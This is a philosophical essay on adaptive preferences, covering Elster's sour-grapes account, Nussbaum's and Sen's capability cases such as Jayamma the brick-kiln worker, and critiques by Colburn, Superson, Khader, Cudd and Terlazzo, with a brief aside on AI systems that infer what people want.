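# Adaptive preferences, and whether measuring options instead of preferences solves the problem

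## What is an adaptive preference?

An adaptive preference is a preference shaped by a person's limited options. Someone who could never get a thing may stop wanting it, or may never start. John Stuart Mill complained in *The Subjection of Women* that men raised women to want submission. Since the 1980s, philosophers and economists have debated adaptive preferences, chiefly because they pose a problem for the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers.

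The usual illustration is a fable by La Fontaine, in which a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares them too green and fit only for louts. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) gave the name "adaptive preferences" to preferences formed in this way. He was criticizing utilitarianism, which in the form he had in mind judges social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. On this view, fencing off the grapes would not reduce the fox's welfare, because he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is sure he will never have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for the fence.

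The second case is real. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian labourer at a brick kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion, but Jayamma did not complain. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework, and she accepted this too as the way things were. She was not meek in general (Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity), but she asked for almost nothing when it came to money and work. The economist Amartya Sen (1985) had such people in mind when he wrote in *The Standard of Living* that the "tamed housewife" and the "hopeless destitute" may have "the courage to desire little".

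The fox wanted the grapes and then stopped wanting them, whereas Jayamma, as far as Nussbaum's account goes, had never wanted equal pay. Nussbaum observes that Elster's theory fits only the fox's pattern, while Sen's examples include people who don't want something because of lifelong habit. The philosopher Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* covers both cases by defining an adaptive preference as one "regimented in response to an agent's set of feasible options".

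That definition leaves open whether anything is wrong with having an adaptive preference. A child who longs to fly like a bird and later drops the wish has adapted too, and Nussbaum thinks the child is probably better off. Bruckner holds that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. Elster objects to the way such preferences form, without the person's awareness. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose theory Ingrid Robeyns summarises in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, objects to those that are at odds with a person's basic flourishing.

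### Preferences, functionings and capabilities

Nussbaum distinguishes two senses in which economists use the word "preference". For Paul Samuelson, a preference is what a person's action reveals, so that to choose a thing is to prefer it. For Gary Becker and for Sen, a preference is a psychological state that, together with beliefs, explains a person's choices. The idea of an adaptive preference requires the psychological sense. Jayamma worked at the kiln for a woman's wage, which reveals only that she preferred the wage to no wage. She could have made the same choice whether she went home furious every night or had stopped minding, and a student of adaptive preferences wants to know which was true.

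Preference satisfaction is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Nussbaum quotes, stated the idea behind it: in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Nussbaum rejects the view but grants that it has a decent starting point in respect for people and reluctance to impose alien standards on them. It differs from the view that welfare is happiness. A mother who wants her son to study abroad gets what she prefers when he leaves, though she may be sad to see him go.

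Sen argues that a person's standard of living depends on the life they manage to lead, and that money and goods are only means to it. He compares two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more, but he has a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he is more undernourished than the other. Sen denies that this richer person has the higher standard of living. He calls the components of a life functionings, which are things a person actually does or is, such as being nourished or taking part in public life. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses that freedom.

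Functionings and capabilities are separate ideas because two people can have the same functioning but different capabilities. The stock example, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Their bodies may be in the same state, so a record of functionings would show no difference between them. But the person who is fasting could eat and has chosen not to, while the starving person has no such choice.

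Standard consumer theory does not account for this difference. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) points out that if every option disappeared except the one a consumer was going to pick anyway, the theory would rate her exactly as well off as before. Sen thinks she may have lost something, because having a choice can matter in itself. He also describes a disabled man who has come to terms with his condition and takes pleasure in small mercies. The man may score quite well on a scale of happiness or fulfilled desire, but a measure of capability would show that he still cannot move about freely.

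### What an adaptive preference is not

A deprived person who seems content or asks for little may not have an adaptive preference, because at least five other conditions look much the same to an observer.

Someone who loses the use of her legs may, some years later, feel about as cheerful as she did before and still accept a cure if offered one. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, in which the distress fades but the preference doesn't change. Sen sees nothing perplexing in a person who says that he still values something he lacks but has "learnt to be happy and satisfied without it". Hugh Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* excludes such changes from its list of the ways preferences shift because they alter how satisfied a person feels without altering what she prefers.

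A person can also choose the best of several bad options. Vasanti, another of the women in Nussbaum's chapter, stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and she was terrified about how she would survive if she left. She believed all along that the beatings were bad. It was sensible to prefer a violent marriage to destitution, and her preference does not show that she was content with the violence. Nussbaum does class Vasanti as a case of adaptation, though the shallowest of her cases, because Vasanti did not yet see herself as having a right not to be abused. That is a claim about how Vasanti understood her situation, and the fact that she stayed would not by itself support it. Robeyns relays Khader's warning that observers are liable to mistake a structural constraint on a woman for a fact about her mind.

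Ignorance is harder to tell apart from adaptation. A villager who drinks from a foul well because nobody has told her that it carries disease clearly does not prefer foul water. The women Nussbaum met in the desert outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, are a harder case. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, yet they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. They "knew no other way". After a government consciousness-raising programme, they protested to the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum reads this as the undoing of an adaptation. But if the programme only supplied facts, one could equally say that the women had always wanted to be healthy and had now learned what health required.

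It matters which reading is right, because more careful versions of the preference-satisfaction view already correct for ignorance. Harsanyi counted people's "true" preferences rather than the ones they happen to show. These are the preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. Facts alone would correct the preferences of the villager at the well, but they might not change Jayamma's, since she presumably knew what the men at the kiln earned.

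The fourth condition is concealment. Suppose a surveyor asks a woman in front of her husband whether she minds handing over her wages. She does mind, but she says she doesn't because of social pressure. Economists call this preference falsification, and it leaves the preference itself unchanged. Nussbaum notes that what women say in the presence of oppression often differs greatly from what they say to people they trust or reveal in covert acts. A single interview is therefore weak evidence of contentment.

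Finally, some people freely make a commitment and then settle into it. A woman with an education and an inheritance enters a convent, takes a vow of poverty, and after ten years no longer wants the things she gave up. Like Jayamma, she has few options, and her preferences match them. But the nun narrowed her options to suit something she already cared about, whereas Jayamma's wants shrank to suit options that other people had narrowed. Elster also distinguishes adaptation from precommitment, in which a person deliberately cuts down her own options, and from character planning, in which she deliberately reshapes her own desires.

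These distinctions affect what an observer can learn by asking, and what would help. With hedonic adaptation only the feeling has changed, so a measure of mood will mislead, but asking the person directly what she wants may still get the right answer. Vasanti's preference was intact, but her choice was a bad guide to it; she eventually left, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. The woman in front of the surveyor has changed only what she reports, and a private conversation might be enough to learn the truth. In each of these cases the person still has a preference that she could act on if circumstances let her. The nun's preferences may really have changed, but she had a hand in changing them, and an official who tried to liberate her from them would not be helping her.

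When a preference is adaptive, the preference itself has changed, so even a better interview cannot bring out a wish for equal pay if the person has none. Jayamma would surely have taken a higher wage if the kiln had offered one, but she seems to have had no inclination to press for it and no sense that she was owed it.

Even so, Jayamma's case is hard to classify. Breakey describes a condition he calls resignation, in which a person still wants something but has learned that nothing she does makes any difference, or has come to believe that her wants give nobody a reason to act. Much of what Nussbaum reports about Jayamma would also fit that description. Sen raises a related difficulty by separating desiring from valuing. He suggests that when poor people don't desire things beyond their means, this may reflect "only an absence of hope" rather than a failure to value those things. If he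 is right, a person's desire can adapt while she still values what she no longer desires, and what she would value on "serious and fearless reflection" may be quite unlike what she now wants. Whether her preference has changed then depends partly on whether "preference" means what she desires or what she values.

An AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words, and then supplies it, has the same problem. If someone in Jayamma's position asked for help making a low wage last the month, the system would help her do that, but its objective would not include the higher wage she never thought to ask for. Some researchers propose that an AI system should instead protect or widen the range of things a person can bring about, without estimating her goals. Whether this avoids the problem of adaptive preferences or creates other blind spots depends largely on whether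 anyone can measure a person's options without first asking what she cares about.

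## Is an adaptive preference bad because of how it was formed?

Elster thinks it is. He objects to the fox's dislike of the grapes because it came about through a process the fox neither chose nor noticed. He might not object if the fox had reached a similar attitude by deliberate effort. Elster worked out this theory in an essay for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) and developed it the next year in his book.

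### The process Elster objects to

Wanting many things that one cannot have is hard to live with. Elster thinks people escape this strain through the kind of mechanism that the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance. Something like a drive, rather than a decision, weakens their desire for the grapes, usually by making them think less of whatever is out of reach. Elster says that this happens "behind my back".

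Elster thinks that a ruler's subjects adapt their preferences because they find frustration intolerable. Their contentment benefits the ruler, but he thinks this benefit doesn't explain why they adapt. Like the historian Paul Veyne, he doubts that rulers can produce such contentment on purpose.

Character planning starts from the same frustration, but here the person understands why she is frustrated and sets out to change her wants so that she can satisfy more of them. She acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. For example, a man who misses a promotion he wanted shows sour grapes if he finds himself thinking that the top job isn't worth having, but he is character planning if he rearranges his life to enjoy the leisure that his lesser job allows. Elster expects that adaptation will tend to overshoot and leave people meeker than their circumstances require, while character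 planners will tend to cultivate the good points of what they can have. Because these are only tendencies, he says that in general one has to look at the actual process to tell the two apart.

Elster cares how a preference was formed because he thinks this affects whether a person is free. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that if being free just meant being able to do whatever one wants, a ruler could free people by conditioning them out of the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Berlin therefore defined freedom mainly by what people are able to do, whatever they want. Elster's position is between these two views. He agrees that satisfying wants that someone else has conditioned, or that have adapted without the person noticing, does not make her free, because those wants are not autonomous. But if she has deliberately shaped her wants to fit her possibilities, he thinks one can fairly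 call her free, even if she wants little.

Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous want. He can list mechanisms that produce non-autonomous wants, but he isn't confident that all the others are autonomous. Ideally, we would ask whether a contented person was free to want otherwise, but Elster's working condition is that she must be free to *do* otherwise. If she wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is also free not to do it, then necessity can't have produced her want. For example, if she goes to church in a town where she knows she could safely stay at home, compulsion doesn't explain why she wants to go. Her want may still come from some other mechanism that makes it non-autonomous. Elster also offers a weaker kind of evidence. If a person wants many things she can't have, this suggests that her wants don't generally shrink to fit her circumstances, which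 is some reason to trust the ones that do fit.

### What an adaptive preference cannot justify

Elster has two arguments against letting adaptive preferences settle what a society should do. The simpler one is that this would be circular, because the exclusion produced the preference that is supposed to justify it. If a fence keeps the fox from the grapes and he stops wanting them as a result, his indifference can't justify the fence.

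A utilitarian can partly answer this by pointing to preferences that change through learning. Sen had observed that a farm worker who is reluctant to move to the city may come to like it there. If the worker has learned something about city life, a utilitarian can give extra weight to his later preference, since he now knows both ways of life. But suppose he has only got used to the city, and would return to his old preference if he moved back to the farm. People would then prefer whichever place they lived in. Elster concludes that a utilitarian who works only with people's rankings would get no guidance from them.

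The other argument is about autonomy, and Elster makes it with a stylised version of the Industrial Revolution. In his pre-industrial society, people want little and get most of it. Industry raises their incomes, but their wants rise faster, so they end up more frustrated. Even so, they would hate to go back, and they would now like still more industry. A utilitarian who works only with rankings cannot say whether the change was good, because people ranked the two societies one way before it and the other way after. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to say that the change was bad, because the total fell. Elster rejects this conclusion because the people have been released from their adaptation and now have wants of their own. He thinks that a large enough gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of welfare. Otherwise, he suggests, handing out tranquillisers would be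 an acceptable way to solve social problems.

Elster stipulates the frustration in this example and does not claim to have shown that it occurred. A utilitarian could also accept the conclusion and say that the contented villagers were better off. Elster replies by appealing to the value of autonomy, which is a weak point in his case because he has just said that he can't define autonomy. The argument from circularity doesn't have this weakness.

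### The fox, the prisoner and the would-be judge

Because the process itself is hard to see, Elster tentatively proposes an outward sign of it. A preference is suspect if a person strictly prefers x to y when she has one set of options, but strictly prefers y to x when she has another. A change in her options may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, without raising the same suspicion.

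The fox shows this sign. He used to prefer eating the grapes to going without, and now he seems to prefer going without. He would not have shown the sign if he had only stopped caring about the grapes. However, he may be a poor model for other cases, because his mistake is partly about the facts. Breakey points out that the fox has acquired a belief that none of his evidence supports, which is irrational whatever one thinks about desires. In an epigraph to *Sour grapes*, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm remarks that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about its object. By contrast, no one reports that Jayamma had false beliefs about her wages.

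Elster illustrates a preference reversal with a concentration camp. A free civilian would rather be free than be a prisoner, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is a prisoner and cannot be free, he may come to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between being free and being a prisoner, and still ranked being a guard last, Elster would credit him with "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

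After ten years, a more ordinary prisoner says that he would rather stay in his cell than leave, reversing his earlier preference. Because he is not free to leave, Elster's condition of freedom to do otherwise can't rule out adaptation. Yet he might have discovered in prison that he loves quiet and study, and learning can reverse a preference too. Elster separates learning from adaptation by asking what happens when the situation changes back, since what a person has learned usually stays with him and an adapted preference does not. If the warden opens the door and the man is soon glad to be out, he had probably adapted. If he asks to come back, he may have learned something about himself, or he may have become dependent on the prison. Elster concedes that addictions, like learning, can be irreversible.

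The third case is a woman who wants to be a judge in a country where only men can be judges. She sees that this wish is making her miserable and decides to get rid of it. She stops following trials, takes up teaching, and dwells on what she enjoys about it until she really would rather teach. This is character planning, so Elster should approve. But her ranking has reversed as completely as the fox's, so her preference would look adaptive by his outward sign, though it isn't by his definition. Presumably he would trust the definition, in which case the sign is unreliable for people who plan their characters thoroughly.

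The would-be judge also poses a bigger problem for Elster. She can now do everything she autonomously wants to do, so his definition makes her free, although the law still bars her from the bench. Ben Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) cites in a note an objection from the philosopher David Zimmerman, who worries that Elster can't tell character planning apart from self-abnegation, in which someone consciously gets rid of desires because her options have been drastically cut. Suppose a minister defended the men-only bench by pointing out that she no longer minds. His defence would be as circular as the one about the fox, because she gave up the wish on account of the law, even though she did so knowingly.

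Elster's two arguments differ in scope. The argument about autonomy applies only to preferences that changed without the person's awareness, while the argument about circularity applies whenever someone defends an exclusion by citing a preference that the exclusion produced.

### Two attempts to repair the theory

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (1992) distinguishes the two processes by their results, arguing that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that, for Bovens, a person with sour grapes changes her preference for a particular thing without reconsidering what she values in things of that kind, while a character planner can also adjust the reasons behind her ranking. The man who decides that the top job isn't worth having may still envy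 a friend's title and push his children towards similar jobs, so his new opinion doesn't fit the rest of his outlook. The would-be judge has changed her outlook too if she now cares about influencing the young instead of holding public office.

Bovens's test has a practical advantage, since an observer could look for incoherence in what a person wants today without reconstructing her past. Zimmerman objected that Bovens was wrong to focus on the content of preferences and missed some important kinds of adaptation as a result. Jayamma, for example, had low expectations about wages and also accepted her husband's spending and her own load of housework. These attitudes are not obviously incoherent, and someone who has adapted to deprivation in every part of her life may have a more coherent outlook than someone who is still struggling against it. Bovens could fairly reply that he only set out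 to distinguish sour grapes from character planning, and that Jayamma had engaged in neither. But his test would then be of little help with the people Sen and Nussbaum worry about.

Colburn returns to how preferences are formed. He agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but he thinks Elster can't explain why. Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains once we remove the wants that bad mechanisms produce, but we can't tell which mechanisms are bad unless we already know what autonomy is.

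Colburn also finds three versions of the contrast between adaptation and character planning in Elster's work, and rejects each. Elster sometimes calls adaptation a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. He sometimes stresses that adaptation is unconscious, but so are the processes that make people hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks those threaten autonomy. And he sometimes says that drives shape adaptive preferences while higher-order preferences shape planned ones. Colburn responds with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. If this higher-order desire leads her to unconsciously suppress her reluctance, she does not seem to have become more autonomous.

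Colburn himself proposes that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they involve covert influence, meaning that the person is "necessarily unaware" of what explains her preference. Merely being unaware of a cause is harmless, since someone can read about the hormones that make her hungry and still want lunch. But the fox could hardly say to himself "I think these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on thinking so. An influence that depends on concealment leaves the person with a preference that she did not settle on for herself. Character planning does not undermine autonomy in this way, because the planner knows why her preferences are changing. Colburn allows that she could even have an expert in covert persuasion change them, since she would know that she had decided to do so.

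Colburn's account explains what is wrong with the fox's attitude better than Elster's does, and it doesn't condemn hunger. I'm less sure that it applies to the deprived. If somebody told Jayamma that she didn't press for equal pay because she had never had any chance of getting it, she might well agree and still not press for it. She would then have kept her preference after learning what caused it, so Colburn would have no covert influence to object to. He could answer that the problem in that case is her situation, not her preference. I don't think this is a bad answer, but it means that the injustice in her case would have to lie in something other than how her preference formed.

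### Can it be wise to adapt?

As Breakey reports it, Bruckner's test for whether an adaptive preference is rational is whether the person would endorse it on examining it, rather than how she acquired it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now an adult, free of them, and she loves the game. Her parents behaved badly, but stopping her from playing would still harm her, so a preference can matter even if it has a bad history.

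The obvious objection to Bruckner's test is that the same conditions may have produced the endorsement too. Friedman's obedient wife might examine her reluctance to wash the dishes and condemn it. Breakey gives a partial answer, using a passage from the Stoic philosopher Epictetus about girls who learn from the age of fourteen that men value them for giving pleasure, and who therefore pin their hopes on adorning themselves. Breakey expects that this preference would not survive reflection if the girls knew what other kinds of happiness were open to them and how brief and risky this one was. His answer covers people who lack the facts, but not a woman who has them and still endorses her own subordination because of values she absorbed in childhood. Bruckner's test relies on her own judgment, so he seems committed to accepting it. His defenders can reply that the alternative is for someone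 else to overrule her.

La Fontaine ends his fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Breakey thinks people are often better off adapting, and he calls the sensible form of this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. In this form, a person loses a desire because, given her situation, having it was not making her happy. Desires she can't satisfy bring disappointment and anxiety, wanting can itself be painful, and pursuing them takes time and effort she could have used for something else. Another argument is that adapting can increase autonomy. Epictetus warned that anyone who can grant or withhold what you want is your master, so a person who stops wanting what others control gains some independence from them.

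Elster accepts this for deliberate Stoic training but thinks few people do anything like it. Breakey replies that many cases fall between Stoic training and the fox. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs, or tells himself to grow up, knows roughly what he is doing. Breakey even includes changes that are largely unconscious, as long as the person is aware on some level that the pursuit is failing and has no reason to expect it to go better. Most real cases probably fall in this range, so it is hard to sort preferences into autonomous and non-autonomous ones by asking whether the person was aware of the change.

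This advice may suit the people who benefit from an unjust arrangement, since a woman who has given up wanting to be a judge is unlikely to campaign against the law that bars her. Breakey answers that reformers can respect her preference and still attack the false beliefs that surround it. Under illiberal laws, a woman may reasonably decide that she doesn't want a working life. But if she goes on to believe that a working life is wrong for all women, including her daughters, she makes the fox's mistake of moving from "it was unwise for me to want this" to "this is not worth wanting".

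For the same reason, Breakey thinks an adaptive preference should count in deciding what may be done to the person who has it, but not in deciding how to distribute opportunities. The woman's preference is a good reason not to force her into a job, but it is no reason to close jobs to other women. It is also a poor reason to keep jobs closed to her, since it made sense only while they were closed. So although Breakey defends the preference that Elster criticises, he comes close to agreeing with Elster about what it can justify.

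### What an observer would have to know

Anyone who wants to judge a preference by how it was formed needs to know its history, but Elster says that direct evidence of how a want formed is "usually unavailable". Asking the person may not help, because she did not notice the process if Elster is right, and could not have been aware of it if Colburn is right. Her present preference doesn't reveal its origin either. Elster remarks that wishful thinking may lead a man to believe he is about to be promoted even when he also has good evidence for it. Similarly, someone might dislike city life because she could never afford to move to a city, even if she would have disliked it anyway.

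An observer also needs to know what the person would want under other conditions. Elster's tests are least informative about the people with the fewest options. A person passes one test by being free to do otherwise, so a prisoner can't pass it even if he has always liked solitude. Checking for a reversal requires a ranking from before the person's options narrowed, which people deprived since birth don't have.

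The remaining possibility is to give people the options and see what they choose. Elster considers a systematic policy of letting people try alternatives without committing themselves, such as rearing them in the countryside every second year. He thinks they would eventually make better-informed choices but would have "less substance as persons". New conditions also create new preferences, so what a person wants afterwards may not be what she would have wanted all along.

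To classify Jayamma's preference this way, an official would have to find out what she hoped for as a girl, whether she noticed herself giving up that hope, and what she would have asked for if the kiln had promoted women. Jayamma might not be able to answer these questions.

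## Is an adaptive preference bad because of what it is for?

An official who judged Jayamma's preference by its content would need to know only what she accepts now, not any of this history. Nussbaum judges preferences in roughly this way, as do the philosophers Anita Superson and Serene Khader, although the three disagree about what makes the content bad.

### Giving up what people have a right to

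Nussbaum reaches her view partly through cases in which adapting seems harmless. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Other children want to be basketball stars, and most of them drop the idea as they grow up. A short man who drops it didn't plan the change and isn't free to be a leading player, so Elster's theory seems to make his new preference suspect. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum replies that it is often good for people to stop wanting what they can't have.

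Elster's real concern was cases like feudalism, under which people did not aspire to political equality or material comfort. Nussbaum agrees that something went wrong there, but she doesn't think Elster can explain what, because a serf and a short person who gives up on a basketball career may have adapted by the same process. For her, the difference is that the serf gave up political equality and material well-being, which "people as people have a right to have", while nobody has a right to a career in basketball.

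Nussbaum lists central capabilities that people have a right to, including bodily health, bodily integrity, political liberties and practical reason, which is the ability to form a conception of a good life and think critically about how to live it. The list determines which preferences count when a society chooses its basic principles. If one woman has grown up not wanting the vote and another has grown up wanting it, only the second woman's preference counts, although habit may have shaped both. Nussbaum accepts this asymmetry because she does not object to preferences for being shaped by habit.

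In a later article, Nussbaum says her approach avoids some of the paternalism in this because the political goal is capability. The state has to make sure everyone can get enough to eat, but anyone may still fast. She also gives people's wishes a supporting role, and thinks it matters that the women near Mahabubnagar were happy with what the government programme did and would not choose to go back to their old lives. This is fairly weak support, because Elster's farm worker also preferred to stay in the city once he had got used to it.

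Nussbaum thinks Jayamma's outlook lacked more than a desire for higher pay. She thinks women in Jayamma's position have to see that their situation is bad and that they are citizens with a right to a better one. So for Nussbaum, part of the problem is how these women saw themselves.

### Desires that serve someone else

Superson's account centres on a woman's view of her own worth. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), she argues that tests like Harsanyi's, which correct for ignorance and poor reasoning, fail to exclude what she calls deformed desires, such as the desire to be servile. The stock example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who seldom forms interests of her own and counts those she does form as less important than her husband's preferences. She could know all the facts about her marriage, be of sound mind, and still want to defer to him.

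In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009), Superson draws on the philosopher Sandra Bartky to explain how deformed desires differ from ordinary ones. Deformed desires form in response to unjust conditions, and satisfying these desires mainly benefits the people who gain from those conditions. They also usually involve deception about what a woman wants or what would be good for her. For example, a woman who works hard to meet the beauty standards of a sexist society may enjoy it, and it may get her dates. But it also takes time and money she could have put into her career, and it leaves her thinking less of her own body. Superson grants that the benefits are real but says they are often short-lived.

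Superson proposes adding a requirement, inspired by Kant, to the usual tests. An agent who appreciates that she is worth as much as anyone else would find it irrational to adopt a desire with these features. But the Deferential Wife may not appreciate her equal worth. Superson says elsewhere that such a woman may reason correctly and understand what intrinsic worth is, but be mistaken about her own worth because of how society has treated her. The requirement therefore shows that a self-respecting person would reject the desire, but not that this woman reasons badly.

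The philosopher Andrea Westlund describes a harder case, a wife who defers to her husband because she thinks the Bible tells her to, and who answers her critics thoughtfully. She might say that she and her husband are equal before God and have different roles. Superson would presumably answer that nobody who took her own equal worth seriously could accept that role, but then Superson and the wife disagree about what equal worth requires rather than about whether the wife is rational.

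Superson asks who benefits, so she can criticise arrangements that a measure of health or schooling would miss, since the Deferential Wife may be well fed and well educated. But some deprivation has no obvious beneficiary. The local government near Mahabubnagar may have saved money while the women there did not ask for clean water, but that hardly seems the main thing wrong with their not asking. Nussbaum can say that the women lacked something everyone should have.

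### Khader's definition and method

Khader thinks other theorists, including Nussbaum and Superson, portray deprived women as generally failing to want what is good for them. She believes the failure is selective. A woman might accept that her husband controls the money, for example, and still hide some of it to pay for her daughter's schooling. Khader therefore wants a definition that identifies what is harmful about a preference without implying that the person who has it can't run her own life.

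Khader calls a preference "inappropriately adaptive" if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if she formed it under conditions that don't support basic flourishing, and if we believe she might give it up after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. She keeps the idea of flourishing minimal and vague. It includes things like adequate nutrition, and she wants people from different cultures to work out the rest by actually talking to each other.

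The third part of the definition is a prediction based on what Khader calls the Flourishing Claim, that people who have options for flourishing tend to choose them. An outsider who thinks a preference is inappropriately adaptive therefore has only a suspicion, which the person herself may show to be wrong.

Suppose an aid worker finds that the women in a poor village refuse to sell their vegetables in the nearest town, though their children don't get enough to eat. That is enough to suspect that the women's preference is adaptive. Before acting on this suspicion, the aid worker should check for three mistakes that Khader thinks practitioners often make.

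One mistake is to treat a limit on what the women can do as a fact about what they want, as an observer might have done with Vasanti. For example, the bus may be unsafe, or their husbands may take whatever they earn.

Another is to treat flourishing as one quantity, when it has many parts that people sometimes have to trade against each other. Khader's example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband, despite the risk of HIV, because refusing would anger him and she could lose her income and physical safety. She cares about her health, but her husband has made her choose between it and her security. An observer who looked only at the HIV risk might wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about her health. The philosopher Ann Cudd, reviewing Khader's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds the example odd, because one could just as well say that the woman is choosing the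 lesser of two evils and would rather die of HIV later than of assault or starvation now. Her values are not distorted on either description.

The aid worker might also mistake a different way of living for deprivation. Perhaps the women do well enough by trading vegetables among themselves, in a way that outsiders don't recognise as a market, and the children are hungry for some other reason.

If the suspicion remains after these checks, the aid worker should discuss it with the women. Together they would decide what flourishing means in the village, what prevents it, and what to do. If the problem is the bus, they should fix it. If some of the women think decent women don't go to town, the aid worker can ask them about that belief, perhaps starting from something else they care about, such as feeding their children.

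Khader applies the same idea to microcredit, which lends small sums to poor women so that they can earn an income. She thinks more income or more choices empower a woman only if they lead to greater flourishing, and a woman who earns more may face more violence at home. Cudd thinks this example lets violent husbands decide what counts as progress, and she would raise the woman's income and also work to reduce the violence.

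Khader can answer much of the worry that her method is paternalistic, because the people concerned help to set the aims. This answer works less well for people who don't want to flourish even after discussion, and Khader concedes that these are difficult cases for her. Cudd suggests looking at the harm such preferences do to others by reinforcing oppression. For example, a mother who teaches her daughters to expect beatings affects their lives as well as her own.

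Cudd also objects to the definition itself. Khader allows that someone can act rationally on an inappropriately adaptive preference, and says that in such cases outsiders should change only the conditions. Cudd asks why we should call the preference adaptive if there is nothing wrong with it and the person is just choosing under bad conditions. The woman who risks HIV seems to fit Khader's definition if we ignore the checks, since her choice endangers her health, she made it in bad conditions, and she would choose differently in better ones. So telling a bad preference from a bad set of options depends heavily on the checks.

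### Do these accounts insult the people they describe?

The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti coined the phrase "bargaining with patriarchy" for the strategies women use to gain security and some power under rules men have made. In one of her examples, a young bride submits to her mother-in-law and expects to have authority over her own daughters-in-law later. An outsider who sees only the submission could easily miss the strategy.

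Uma Narayan uses this idea to challenge a common Western view of veiling. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, she contrasts bargainers with "dupes of patriarchy", who wholly accept its norms, and "prisoners of patriarchy", whom others force to comply. The Sufi Pirzada women she discusses know that the burqa is uncomfortable and makes them prone to injury, but they also worry about their reputations and understand the economic and political consequences of going without it. She compares them to Western women who don't want to be seen in public without makeup. Narayan doesn't deny that patriarchy has deformed some of the Pirzada women's desires, but she thinks they still make genuine, reflective choices.

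The philosopher Harriet Baber goes further and doubts that such women have adaptive preferences at all. She thinks that Jayamma settled for second best, and that Vasanti preferred a package that included abuse along with a home and basic necessities. Baber also discusses Srey Mom, who had been sold into slavery and, when she had the chance to leave prostitution, partly wanted to stay because the community outside would ostracise her. Baber thinks it begs the question to assume that a choice like this is uninformed. She says that whether any particular woman is bargaining or has a deformed preference is an empirical question, though she expects that most are rational choosers.

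Khader can accept nearly all of this, since two of her three checks are meant to identify bargainers. It is harder for Nussbaum to accept, because a shrewd bargainer with no prospect of better pay might complain as little as Jayamma did. Still, a description can be true even if it is insulting. Cudd makes a related point against Khader's claim that adaptive preferences are not failures of autonomy. Khader defends the claim partly by pointing to the bad consequences of development workers treating people as lacking autonomy, and Cudd replies that those consequences don't show that people have it.

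Some women sincerely believe in the norm and are not bargaining. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014), the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo describes a woman who wants to have her genitals cut and, on careful reflection, thinks uncut genitals are ugly. Terlazzo thinks a state should let this woman live by her own convictions (primary recognition respect) and treat her as an authority on her own good (secondary recognition respect). Nussbaum can provide the first kind of respect, because she wants to guarantee opportunities without forcing people to use them. But if the state adopts Nussbaum's list as the truth about what makes a life human, it tells this woman that her convictions could never be compatible with her flourishing.

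Terlazzo contrasts the US Constitution with the Declaration of Independence. The Constitution gives every state two senators, and a citizen who disagrees has merely lost a political argument. The Declaration states as a self-evident truth that all men are created equal, so anyone who disagrees is officially wrong about what is valuable. She thinks governments should avoid taking official positions on what is valuable when they can, though she doesn't claim they must never do so.

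In the late 1990s Nussbaum moved towards the political liberalism of John Rawls, which looks for principles of justice that people with different religions and philosophies can all endorse. She now offers her list as one that citizens can accept for political purposes. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's treatment of adaptive preferences has not changed to match, so Terlazzo's objection still stands. For Nussbaum, a capability requires inner readiness as well as outside help, so a child who has a book but can't read does not have the capability to read. Terlazzo argues that for some capabilities this readiness includes valuing the thing in question. Someone who has learned to think only of herself, for example, is in a meaningful sense unable to care for others. If so, a woman who sees no value in a capability doesn't fully have it, and is in no position to turn it down. She can show that her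 preference isn't adaptive only by giving it up. If the definition of an adaptive preference also requires deprivation, the state would treat a woman from a privileged home who held the same opinion as an authority on it.

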